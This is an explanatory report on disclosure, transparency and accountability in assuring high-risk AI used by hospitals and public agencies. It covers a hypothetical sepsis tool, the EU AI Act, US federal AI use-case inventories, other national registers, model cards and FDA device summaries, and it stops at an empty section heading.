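# Disclosure and Transparency in the Quality Assurance of High-Risk AI in Healthcare and Government

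## What quality assurance is, and what disclosure does in it

Quality assurance is the planned activities that justify confidence that a system meets stated requirements. Hospitals have long used it for laboratory tests and X-ray machines. Hospitals and public bodies now also run artificial intelligence (AI) systems that influence who gets treatment, who receives a benefit and whom an agency investigates. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the EU's law on AI, notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. That makes it hard to tell whether, say, an applicant for a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

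A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights. Laws define the category differently, and US federal policy uses the term "high-impact". The provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the hospital, agency or other body that uses it. The affected person is the patient, claimant or other person about whom the deployer uses the system's output.

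Disclosure means giving specified information about a system to a specified audience. Transparency means that an audience can obtain, understand and use the information it needs, so an organisation can disclose a great deal without being transparent.

### One sepsis tool, five activities

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and delays in treating it cause deaths. A hypothetical sepsis tool reads pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from the patient record, calculates a risk score, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold.

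In disclosure, the provider gives the hospital a document that sets out the training data, the threshold and the measured performance, for example that the tool flags 80% of patients who develop sepsis. An explanation is narrower because it gives reasons for only one output. For instance, a line beside the alert might attribute the high score to falling blood pressure.

Testing produces new evidence. Suppose the hospital runs the tool silently on 1,000 of its own patients, a form of local validation (testing a system on the deployer's own population and workflow before relying on it). Fifty of the patients develop sepsis, and the tool flags 40 of them, which matches the 80% the provider promised. It also flags 190 of the 950 patients without sepsis. The provider's claim was accurate, but 190 of the 230 alerts, about 83%, are false alarms that nurses will still have to answer when the tool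 is in use.

In an independent audit, a party that neither built nor runs the system examines it against stated criteria. An auditor might ask whether the 1,000 patients were a fair sample, or whether the hospital counted an alert as a success when a doctor had already started antibiotics.

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. If nurses report missed cases and the hospital does not change the threshold, a regulator that can demand reasons and order a change can hold the hospital accountable. Publishing the threshold on a website does not make the hospital accountable. It also does not provide redress, which means correcting a wrong decision and the harm it caused.

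### Who needs to know what

*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. A high-risk system has at least four audiences, and one document will rarely serve them all.

| Audience | What it needs | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including journalists, researchers and legislators | That the system exists, what it is for, who runs it, where the evidence is | Which hospitals use the tool, and with what results |
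| Deployers | Intended use, performance by patient group, known limits, changes between versions | Whether the provider ever tested the tool on children |
| Regulators and auditors | Material close to the source: technical documentation, test data, logs, sometimes code | Patient-level test results and the rule for counting a success |
| Affected persons | That a system played a part in their case, what it contributed, how to contest the result | Whether an alert, or the lack of one, influenced their treatment |

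Deployers often receive information about a model as a model card, a structured summary of its purpose, data, performance and limits. US health regulators have moved to drop their rules on model cards. Some of the information that regulators and auditors need goes only to them, in confidence.

Laws do not always require disclosure to the people with the most at stake. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, found that the main transparency duties in the draft EU AI Act were owed by providers to deployers. They point out that in most public-sector uses, citizens face a lot of risk while deployers face little.

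### From information to a better outcome

Disclosure improves an outcome only if the right audience receives the information, understands it, can check it and can act on it, and the discloser then responds. A truthful disclosure can fail at any of these steps.

Getting disclosed information to the people who need it is often difficult. A provider may tell a hospital's purchasing office that it never tested a tool on children, but nobody tells the paediatric ward. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about the algorithms they had outsourced. The minister responsible for one algorithm had no information on its quality and pointed to the supplier.

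Readers must also understand what is disclosed. A nurse who reads that the tool flags 80% of cases may conclude that four in five alerts are right, but in the example above only about one in six is. Patients start with less knowledge than nurses. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) quotes a review of informed consent in which most studies linked less schooling to poorer understanding and recall.

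A reader may understand a claim but have no way to check it. The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica flagged it for racial bias, and journalists and computer scientists have since partly reconstructed it from outside. Even so, Busuioc and colleagues quote the conclusion that it "may still be biased, but we can't tell". This problem also hurts honest providers, because people have no more reason to trust a true claim than a false one if nobody can verify it.

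Knowledge changes little when people have no way to act on it. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Those who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. Even when people can act, knowledge is not always enough. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that only about 15% of people who leave retirement-investment seminars planning to change their investments do so.

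The last step is the discloser's response, which can easily fail when complaints go only to the party with a reason to ignore them. Under the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021, deployers were to report malfunctions to the provider, the provider monitored its own product, and regulators depended largely on what the provider passed on. Busuioc and colleagues call this a closed information circuit, and they also objected that affected people could not complain to the authorities. The law has since changed on this second point, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, refers to complaints under Article 85.

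### Why accountability needs disclosure, and why explanations are a poor substitute

Busuioc and colleagues treat disclosure as the first phase of accountability. A court, parliament or audit office cannot question conduct it does not know about, so it first needs accurate information. It must then use that information to demand justification, and impose consequences if the justification falls short. Disclosure is therefore necessary but not sufficient. When a public body publishes everything and nothing follows, Busuioc and colleagues blame the weak accountability process rather than the disclosure. This seems logically right, but it is less help to an official deciding whether to pay for a register or an inspector, because it never treats ignored disclosures as evidence against disclosure.

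Disclosure lets outsiders see the material itself, such as code, training data and records of design choices, while in communication the holder of the material tells outsiders about it. In an older case, the European Central Bank, under pressure to open up, resisted releasing raw records and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. With AI, the provider usually supplies both the model and the account of the model, and no outsider checks that the two match.

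Many explanation techniques build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The second model may weigh the inputs differently or use different ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin observes that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. On a hospital ward, the explanation beside an alert might name falling blood pressure when the model had mainly relied on a doctor's order for a blood culture, which reflects an existing suspicion of infection. The nurse would then think the tool had detected something new.

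Different explanation techniques can attribute the same decision to different features, even when a provider uses them in good faith. A provider acting in bad faith can choose a flattering explanation, and researchers have shown that a model's owner can also manipulate explanations to hide bias from outside auditors.

Busuioc and colleagues argue that public bodies should require providers, by contract, to give up proprietary protection, and should choose models that people can read directly wherever these perform well enough. They concede that opaque models clearly do better in some domains. Critics often object that open models invite cheating. Busuioc and colleagues, again drawing on Rudin, reply that "cheating" is harmless in a well-designed system. For example, a borrower who clears an overdraft to raise a credit score has become a better risk. In their view, the systems people can game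 are those that rely on poor proxies, such as water use as a sign of benefit fraud. This argument applies better to credit scoring than to fraud detection, where even a good indicator may become less useful once fraudsters know about it.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize a regulatory technique in which a law-maker requires one party to give another a standard package of information to help it choose well. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred such mandates in lending, medicine, insurance and other fields, and surveyed the empirical studies of how they work. They conclude that the technique regularly fails because it depends on an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by law-makers, disclosers and readers. If each of the five links above held 80% of the time, independently of the others,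 the chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the links are not independent, because a hospital with a good data team will probably do better at all of them. This fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that disclosure helps least those who need help most.

They also argue that disclosure does damage:

- It crowds out other information. Patients already receive mandatory notices on privacy, advance directives and treatment choices, while only around half follow their treatment as prescribed, and teaching them to do so competes for the same attention.
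- It can weaken substantive protection. US courts may strike out an oppressive contract term partly because the seller hid it, and a correctly delivered form removes that ground even if the term is as bad as before.
- It lets law-makers regard the job as done and skip harder rules.

Compliance also costs money. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up its programme under one statute on advance directives. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

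Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandatory disclosure is too strong. *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, charges them with overreach for ignoring many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Their definition also limits what their evidence can show about AI, because they studied notices to lay people facing a choice. They do not deny that information can help. A patient on a ward does not choose the sepsis tool, so their evidence counts heavily against a patient notice as a safety measure, but it has little bearing on a test report read by a hospital statistician or an auditor. Their point about lawmakers applies to every audience, though, because a legislature can order a register of AI systems and never set a performance standard. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) advises working out which problems need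 a real regulatory response and what kind would help.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) doubt that seeing inside an algorithmic system is enough to understand or govern it, and they set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal. Busuioc and colleagues reply that transparency was never meant to do the governing, and that the argument overlooks expert readers. Lay citizens may learn little from source code, but journalists, regulators and scholars can raise the alarm on their behalf, and several have done so despite having to reverse-engineer secret models. The disagreement depends largely on whether a competent reader exists and has the time. A national benefits system probably has such a reader, but a small council's housing tool may not, and Busuioc and colleagues themselves expect regulators to be short of staff and expertise.

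The philosopher Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may limit themselves to reasons outsiders can follow, and so lose part of their expertise. For example, a nurse who has to write down a reason for overriding each sepsis alert may start following alerts that she judges from experience to be wrong.

### What the EU counts as high-risk, and from when

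The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most developed attempt to write such duties into general law. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: it bans some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, sets transparency duties for a further group such as chatbots, and places few duties on the rest. The high-risk duties include risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and instructions for use.

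An AI system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first, through product safety law, applies when the system is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (the procedure that establishes whether a product meets legal requirements). Annex I includes the medical device regulations, so a sepsis tool that needs this assessment as a medical device is high-risk. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude functions that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people or property.

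A system can also be classified as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers certain systems that decide access to essential public services, and uses in education, employment and biometric identification. A provider can avoid this classification under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must then document that assessment before marketing the system, show it to authorities on request, and still register the system in an EU database. The Commission consulted on draft classification guidelines between May and July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt's page *AI Act*.

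The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The original Act set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, with all rules applying a year later. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

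Two other provisions affect hospitals and agencies planning around these dates. First, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it may limit the AI Act's duties there, so the rules for medical devices could still change. Second, a provider that lawfully marketed at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030, when providers and deployers must comply even if the design hasn't changed.

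## Deciding which systems are high-risk and listing them publicly

A public register is a published list of the AI systems that public bodies use, with set fields for each. Assurance starts with the register because outsiders cannot ask for the test results of a system they do not know exists. An agency has to find its systems, decide which are high-risk, approve any exemptions, publish an entry for each system and keep the entries current.

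Most of the evidence on how these steps fail comes from the United States. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued the current policy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It requires agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year and post a public version. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. The agencies classed 445 of them (12%) as high-impact, and almost half of those belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals.

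These totals are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. Government Executive put the growth since 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* evidently used a higher 2024 figure as its baseline. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the reporting had changed, rather than the agency's use of AI.

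### Finding every system

No single record lists all of an agency's systems. A contract search misses tools that staff built themselves and functions that a supplier added in an update. For example, a sepsis tool may arrive as a new feature of the patient record software, without a separate purchase. Whoever compiles the list should also check security approvals and privacy assessments, and ask each department what it uses.

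OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to include in their inventories AI embedded in other software, as well as uses in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired. When in doubt, agencies should include a use. They may report 20 everyday uses collectively, such as sorting email or drafting documents, unless a particular use is high-impact. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most research. M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a rules-only program that wrongly stops someone's benefit would not appear.

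Omissions are common even within these limits:

- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* that the tax agency's inventory omitted use cases. The tax agency accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.
- According to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), the bureau's top AI official counted 139 approved uses, more than double the entries in its public inventory. Some of that gap may be growth since the FBI published its entries in January.
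- An inspector general found 66 uses on the internal list of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that the department had kept out of public reporting without formal justification, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) recounts.

In all three cases someone compared the register with another source, which is how omissions are usually found. Useful sources include contracts, budgets, court filings and officials' speeches. Registers can also include entries that don't belong. In an earlier review, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the DHS inventory was not AI.

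### Classifying systems near the threshold

M-25-21 classifies AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used for certain purposes, including diagnosing patients and assessing their risk, identifying criminal suspects, and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. The presumption would cover the sepsis tool if a VA hospital ran it. An official who thinks that a system used for one of these purposes is not high-impact must document the reasons and notify the agency's chief AI officer.

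High-impact uses must meet minimum safeguards, such as testing and a route of appeal, so an agency has less work to do if it places a system just below the threshold. Agencies across the government put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". DHS uses this category heavily. Tech Policy Press's *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts 238 DHS uses. The department classed 55 of them as high-impact, 134 as not high-impact, and 49 as presumed high-impact but determined not.

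One of the 49 is ELITE, which extracts addresses for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) from records such as warrants. DHS argues that officers review and validate the leads before acting. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that an output inevitably influences the people who review it. That argument is too broad, since it would make almost any search tool high-impact. Her example of a border surveillance tower is stronger. The tower's software identifies moving objects that are probably people and, according to DHS, "merely alerts" agents. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go, and nobody reviews the objects the software doesn't flag.

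M-25-21 partly supports both sides. OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. It also says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an officer's check is not enough to justify a downgrade. Whoever classifies a system would do better to ask what would have happened to the person without its output. Without the tower's output, probably nothing would have happened to the person it detected.

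Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision process than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. Her test would cover more systems and create more work for agencies, but it would leave them less room to argue that a system is not high-risk.

Several patterns suggest that an agency is classifying systems to avoid duties. One is a cluster of entries just below the threshold, particularly if they share wording. Another is a label that changes near a deadline. FedScoop found that several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 compliance date, in some cases removing the high-impact label. A third is a number of high-impact systems that doesn't fit the agency's mission. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest inventory,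 with 447 active uses, but reports very few as high-impact.

### Approving exemptions

Agencies can exempt a high-impact system from the safeguards by running it as a pilot or by granting a waiver. Pilots must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify them. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must personally make a written, system-specific finding that a safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report that finding to OMB within 30 days and certify it again each year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. When the use is secret, they must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements they waived for each.

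Agencies can also withhold all or part of an entry on the same grounds that allow them to refuse a freedom-of-information request. OMB does not let them withhold information to avoid embarrassment or to conceal errors or violations of law, and it expects them to publish the rest of an entry when only some details are sensitive.

These controls depend heavily on one official, the agency's chief AI officer, who also has the job of promoting AI there. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DHS widened the power of its chief AI officer, who may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. M-25-21 allows waivers only from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

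### What a useful entry contains

An entry is useful if a stranger can tell from it what the system does to people and where to find the evidence. That takes at least:

- a permanent identifier, the responsible office and a contact
- the provider, the product and the version
- the decision the output feeds into, who it affects and what staff do with it
- the classification, with the reason for it
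- the start date, the current status and the date of the last revision
- the data the system uses
- measured performance, or a link to the test report and impact assessment
- how an affected person can contest a result

OMB's form covers much of this, including purpose, outputs, supplier, start date and training data. Its weakness is that agencies mostly report whether they did something rather than what they found. For deployed high-impact uses, the questions on testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals are multiple choice, so an agency can answer all of them without giving an error rate.

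This helps explain two verdicts on the DHS inventory that seem to conflict. In February 2026, GAO found that the inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, an analysis for Just Security, that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. They argued that the public cannot use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of specific systems. GAO's finding was about whether the required information was present, and an inventory can meet that requirement but still be of little use to a reader. DHS also revised its entries between the two reviews, and some lost information.

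The entry for Mobile Fortify illustrates the problem. ICE officers use this app to send photographs of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). ICE discloses that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. Asked whether anyone monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results or error rate. The answer is probably a standard option, since OMB made that question multiple choice. If so, the remedy is to change the form to require agencies to give the latest result and its date.

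Stock phrases are easy to spot because they would be true of any system. Very short descriptions are a related sign. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) notes that descriptions in the federal inventory are typically one sentence long. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* found that the FBI often bought its high-impact systems from vendors it did not meaningfully name. Without the vendor's name, an outsider cannot look for tests of the same product elsewhere.

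Even inventory entries with little detail can expose a problem. The Department of Justice's January 2026 inventory showed that the FBI had not completed the required risk steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses, as FedScoop (2026) reported. The deadline was more than two months away, so Congress and the press had time to ask about it.

### Keeping entries current

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for putting safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with the one from January:

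| System | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers | Downgraded from high-impact, with the completed safeguard answers erased | None |
| Visa applicant database with facial recognition | Downgraded from high-impact | Works as an advanced search, not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE's licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025 | Moved back to "pilot", with the safeguard answers erased | None |
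| ICE's translation service | Moved from "pre-deployment" to "deployed", with a start date of June 2025 | None, but the entry names the vendor, risks and mitigations |
| A customer-query assistant for airport security staff | Deleted | None |

The mobile identity tool is the most worrying case. Under M-25-21, agencies should publish a summary of each determination with its justification, but OMB's later reporting instructions set a publication deadline only for waivers, so this tool's downgrade came without an explanation, although it needed one most. The licence plate tool's status as a pilot also looks doubtful after months of operation.

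The translation service shows a different failure, late reporting. Its entry is good, but ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. Mobile Fortify went into use in May 2025 and, according to FedScoop, appeared in the inventory published the following January. Annual reporting makes such delays normal, because a system launched just after one inventory can run for most of a year before the next. Readers can detect them by comparing an entry's start date with the date it first appeared. Requiring agencies to publish an entry before a system goes live would prevent these delays.

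Readers can make such comparisons only if old versions remain available and each system keeps its identifier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some agencies' entries lack unique identifiers, so a renamed system can look like one system retired and another added. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) sets a good example by showing the dates of its first release and its current file. Anyone who relies on a register should still save a dated copy.

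### How six schemes compare

The main government schemes differ most in what they leave out and in whether anyone checks the entries.

| Scheme | Who must publish | What it records | Main exemptions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Civilian federal agencies, yearly | Each use: purpose, outputs, supplier, data, and safeguards if high-impact | Defence, intelligence, most research, rules-only software | OMB collects; GAO and inspectors general audit some |
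| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and many of their public bodies | Each tool: a short summary, then owner, supplier, role in the decision, data and risks | Tools with little influence on decisions and no contact with the public; security grounds | A central government team reviews records before publication |
| Dutch algorithm register | National and local bodies, with no general legal duty | Each algorithm, including simple ones: purpose, legal basis, data, human role | Mainly defence, intelligence and criminal investigation | No routine outside check |
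| Canada's federal AI register | Federal institutions | Each system: purpose, status, developer, users, data | Security-sensitive systems | The Treasury Board Secretariat compiles it |
| Australian transparency statements | Most national agencies | One statement per agency, not per system | Defence and intelligence | The Digital Transformation Agency sets the standard |
| EU database | Providers of Annex III systems, and public bodies that use them | Each system: provider, purpose, status | Police, migration and border entries are not public; Annex I products are outside it | National authorities enforce; the Commission runs the database |

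The sizes of public registers are hard to compare. The Dutch register passed 1,000 algorithms in 2025, partly because it includes simple ones. Canada's opened in November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The UK standard had produced only 33 records by January 2025, about a year after the government made it mandatory for departments. A long register can also have large gaps. When the Dutch national audit office surveyed central government in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems, only about 5% of which were in the public register.

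The EU database has the strongest rule on timing, because providers must register a system before they put it on the market. They must also register systems they exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3), so outsiders can see and challenge those exemptions. However, the database will probably be of little use to hospitals, because it leaves out Annex I products, including medical devices such as the sepsis tool.

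*Health Canada’s Disclosure and Use of AI Raises Questions Around Effectiveness and Accountability* (Spichak, 2026) is a critical news report on what Canada's federal health department discloses about its AI and how it uses it, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research on 13 November 2026. A register entry can help answer questions about both effectiveness and accountability only if it includes measured results and names who must answer for them.

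Australia's statements each describe a whole agency, so a reader cannot look up a particular system. An independent website, the APS AI Tracker, saves successive versions of the statements and uses an AI model to label the changes. These labels need checking; for example, the tracker classed a new contact email address as a "substantive" change.

The most striking case is the body that helps administer Australia's public hospital funding. APS AI Tracker's *National Health Funding Body* records that the agency rewrote its statement in May 2026 and dropped a promise not to use AI-assisted outputs for decision-making. The agency also dropped its commitments to write internal AI policies and to follow proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and no longer mentioned mandatory staff training. The new statement names the tools the agency used, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, promises a yearly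 review and plans a register of AI uses. It still promises that a person will assess every AI-assisted output. The revision gives more information about current use but commits the agency to less. It does not prove that the agency now uses AI to make decisions, but the public can no longer hold the agency to its earlier promise not to.

Other Australian statements show why counting completed fields is a weak check. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* finds all eight required elements present, including the date of the last update, but that date is February 2025 and the agency changed the text in October 2026. The tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* also finds all eight in the financial markets regulator's statement, which added an internal register and reporting of high-risk uses in March 2026. Surveillance and enforcement are the uses most likely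 to harm someone, but according to the same entry, the regulator warns that it may not disclose AI it uses for them.

### Estimating what a register leaves out

Two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many systems exist. Suppose a city's register holds 60 systems. A researcher searches the city's contracts and finds 40 systems, 15 of which are also on the register. Together, the two lists contain 60 + 40 − 15 = 85 different systems.

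The register contains 15 of the 40 systems in the contract search, or 37.5%. If it catches the same share of all systems, its 60 entries are 37.5% of the total:

60 ÷ (15/40) = 60 × 40 / 15 = 160

On this estimate, 75 systems are on neither list. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 105 to 205.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system on the register is no more likely than any other to turn up in the contract search. This is rarely true, because large, expensive, well-known systems tend to be on both lists and small tools bought cheaply by one office tend to be on neither. As a result, the calculation overestimates how complete the register is.

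Suppose the city really has 280 systems, 40 prominent and 240 obscure. The register catches 75% of the prominent ones and the contract search independently catches 40%, so 30 are on the register, 16 are in the search results and 12 are in both. For the obscure ones, the rates are 12.5% and 10%, which gives 30, 24 and 3. The totals are again 60, 40 and 15, so the formula still gives 160 instead of 280.

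Other errors raise the estimate. If the researcher misses five matches because the register and the contracts use different names, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 240. It also rises if the contract search picks up products that are not AI. A researcher should therefore check matches and definitions by hand before treating 160 as a probable minimum. The researcher should then ask the city about the 25 systems that appear in its contracts but not on its register, since each is either an omission or an exemption that someone should be able to explain.

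## Documenting a system for the people who buy and run it

Once a hospital or agency has found and classified a system, it has to decide whether to buy it, where to use it and how closely to watch it. The provider holds most of the facts needed for these decisions, and a model card is a common way to pass them on. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed this one- to two-page format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*.

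### What to ask the provider

| Item | What the provider should state | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and population | The people, setting and staff the system is for, and uses to avoid | Whether to buy it, and in which wards or offices to switch it on |
| Data | Source, dates, and whom the provider left out | Whether local people and records are similar enough |
| Target outcome | The exact event the model predicts, and how the provider identified it in past records | Whether the score is relevant to the decision at hand |
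| Performance with uncertainty | Counts of right and wrong outputs at a stated threshold, with confidence intervals | Where to set the threshold, and how many staff to assign |
| Subgroup results | The same counts by age, sex, ethnicity and relevant conditions | Whether to exclude a group or add a check for it |
| Known failures | Conditions that cause errors, and incidents at other sites | Staff training and backup procedures |
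| Maintenance plan | Who monitors the model, how often it changes, and when support ends | The deployer's own monitoring budget, and when to retest |
| Funding | Who paid for development and testing, and how the provider earns money from use | How much independent evidence to demand |

Buyers easily overlook the target outcome, which is what the system was trained to predict. The developer of a sepsis tool, for example, has to choose which past patients count as cases. If the developer counted every patient for whom a doctor ordered antibiotics, the tool learned to predict the doctor's suspicion and may add little to it. Similarly, a benefit-fraud model trained on past investigations may mostly predict whom the agency tends to investigate.

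*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a tool that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The tool predicted future costs, not medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool gave Black patients lower scores. A buyer who knew that the tool predicted costs could have asked about this disparity before using it.

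Performance figures mean little without the counts behind them. Suppose a provider tests its sepsis tool on 300 patients, 15 of whom have sepsis, and the tool flags 12 of the 15. The provider can truthfully advertise that the tool flags 80% of cases, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 55% to 93%. If the tool had flagged 400 of 500 cases, the interval would be about 76% to 83%. Subgroup counts are even smaller. If only three of the 15 patients were on dialysis, the dialysis unit could learn almost nothing from the test.

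A buyer also needs to know how common the condition was among the test patients. Suppose the tool flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it. About 41% of its alerts are right in an intensive care unit where 15% of patients have sepsis, compared with about 8% on a ward where 2% have it. If the provider documents only the intensive care result, ward staff will expect alerts to be right far more often than they are.

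A provider's funding can give it a reason to prefer one kind of error. In WISeR, a pilot in six US states, AI vendors help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI policy, reports that part of the vendors' pay comes from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This gap does not prove that the payment terms influenced the model, since a cautious system that refers hard cases to people would also produce one. But a buyer who knows the terms has good reason to ask for independent figures on wrongful denials.

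### The EU's instructions for use and technical file

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, and what could reduce them
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or rights
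- where applicable, how the system can help explain its output, and how to interpret that output
- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
- when appropriate, what input data the system needs, and relevant information on the training, validation and test data
- changes that the provider planned in advance and included in the first conformity assessment
- measures for human oversight
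- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

The article requires subgroup results and training data only "when appropriate", which gives providers some room to leave out the information buyers often need most. It also does not expressly require confidence intervals or the source of funding.

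Annex IV sets out a much fuller technical file. The provider must write the file before marketing the system, keep it up to date, and make it available to the authorities and to any outside body that assesses conformity. It has nine parts:

1. a general description, including versions and the user interface
2. the development process
3. how the system works, its limits, and how people monitor and control it
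4. why the chosen performance measures suit the system
5. the risk management system
6. changes over the system's lifetime
7. the technical standards the provider applied
8. the EU declaration of conformity
9. the plan for monitoring the system after sale

The part of the regulator's file on development would help a hospital most. It covers what the provider designed the system to optimise, the main design choices and assumptions, where the data came from, how the provider labelled them, and signed and dated test reports. The file therefore covers the target outcome, which the deployer's instructions are not explicitly required to include. The Act gives deployers no general right to the file, so a hospital has to negotiate for this material. For a sepsis tool that is high-risk because it is a medical device, the provider's duties to prepare the file and supply the instructions begin in August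 2028.

### The FDA's public summaries

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and publishes summaries of devices it has allowed onto the market. Most AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer writes the summary, which contains:

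- the applicant's name and contact details, and the date
- the name of the device and of its predicate
- a description of the device and its intended use
- a comparison of its technology with the predicate's
- laboratory tests, and any clinical tests, that the manufacturer relied on
- the conclusions from those tests

A manufacturer can also file a statement promising to supply safety and effectiveness information on request, in which case the public gets no summary. The standard fields do not cover training data, subgroup results or maintenance. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that manufacturers add a model card.

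The format reflects the legal test of equivalence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 510(k) route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI. A buyer who takes "substantially equivalent" to mean "shown to work in patients" will be wrong about many AI devices cleared through 510(k).

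### The 31 source attributes

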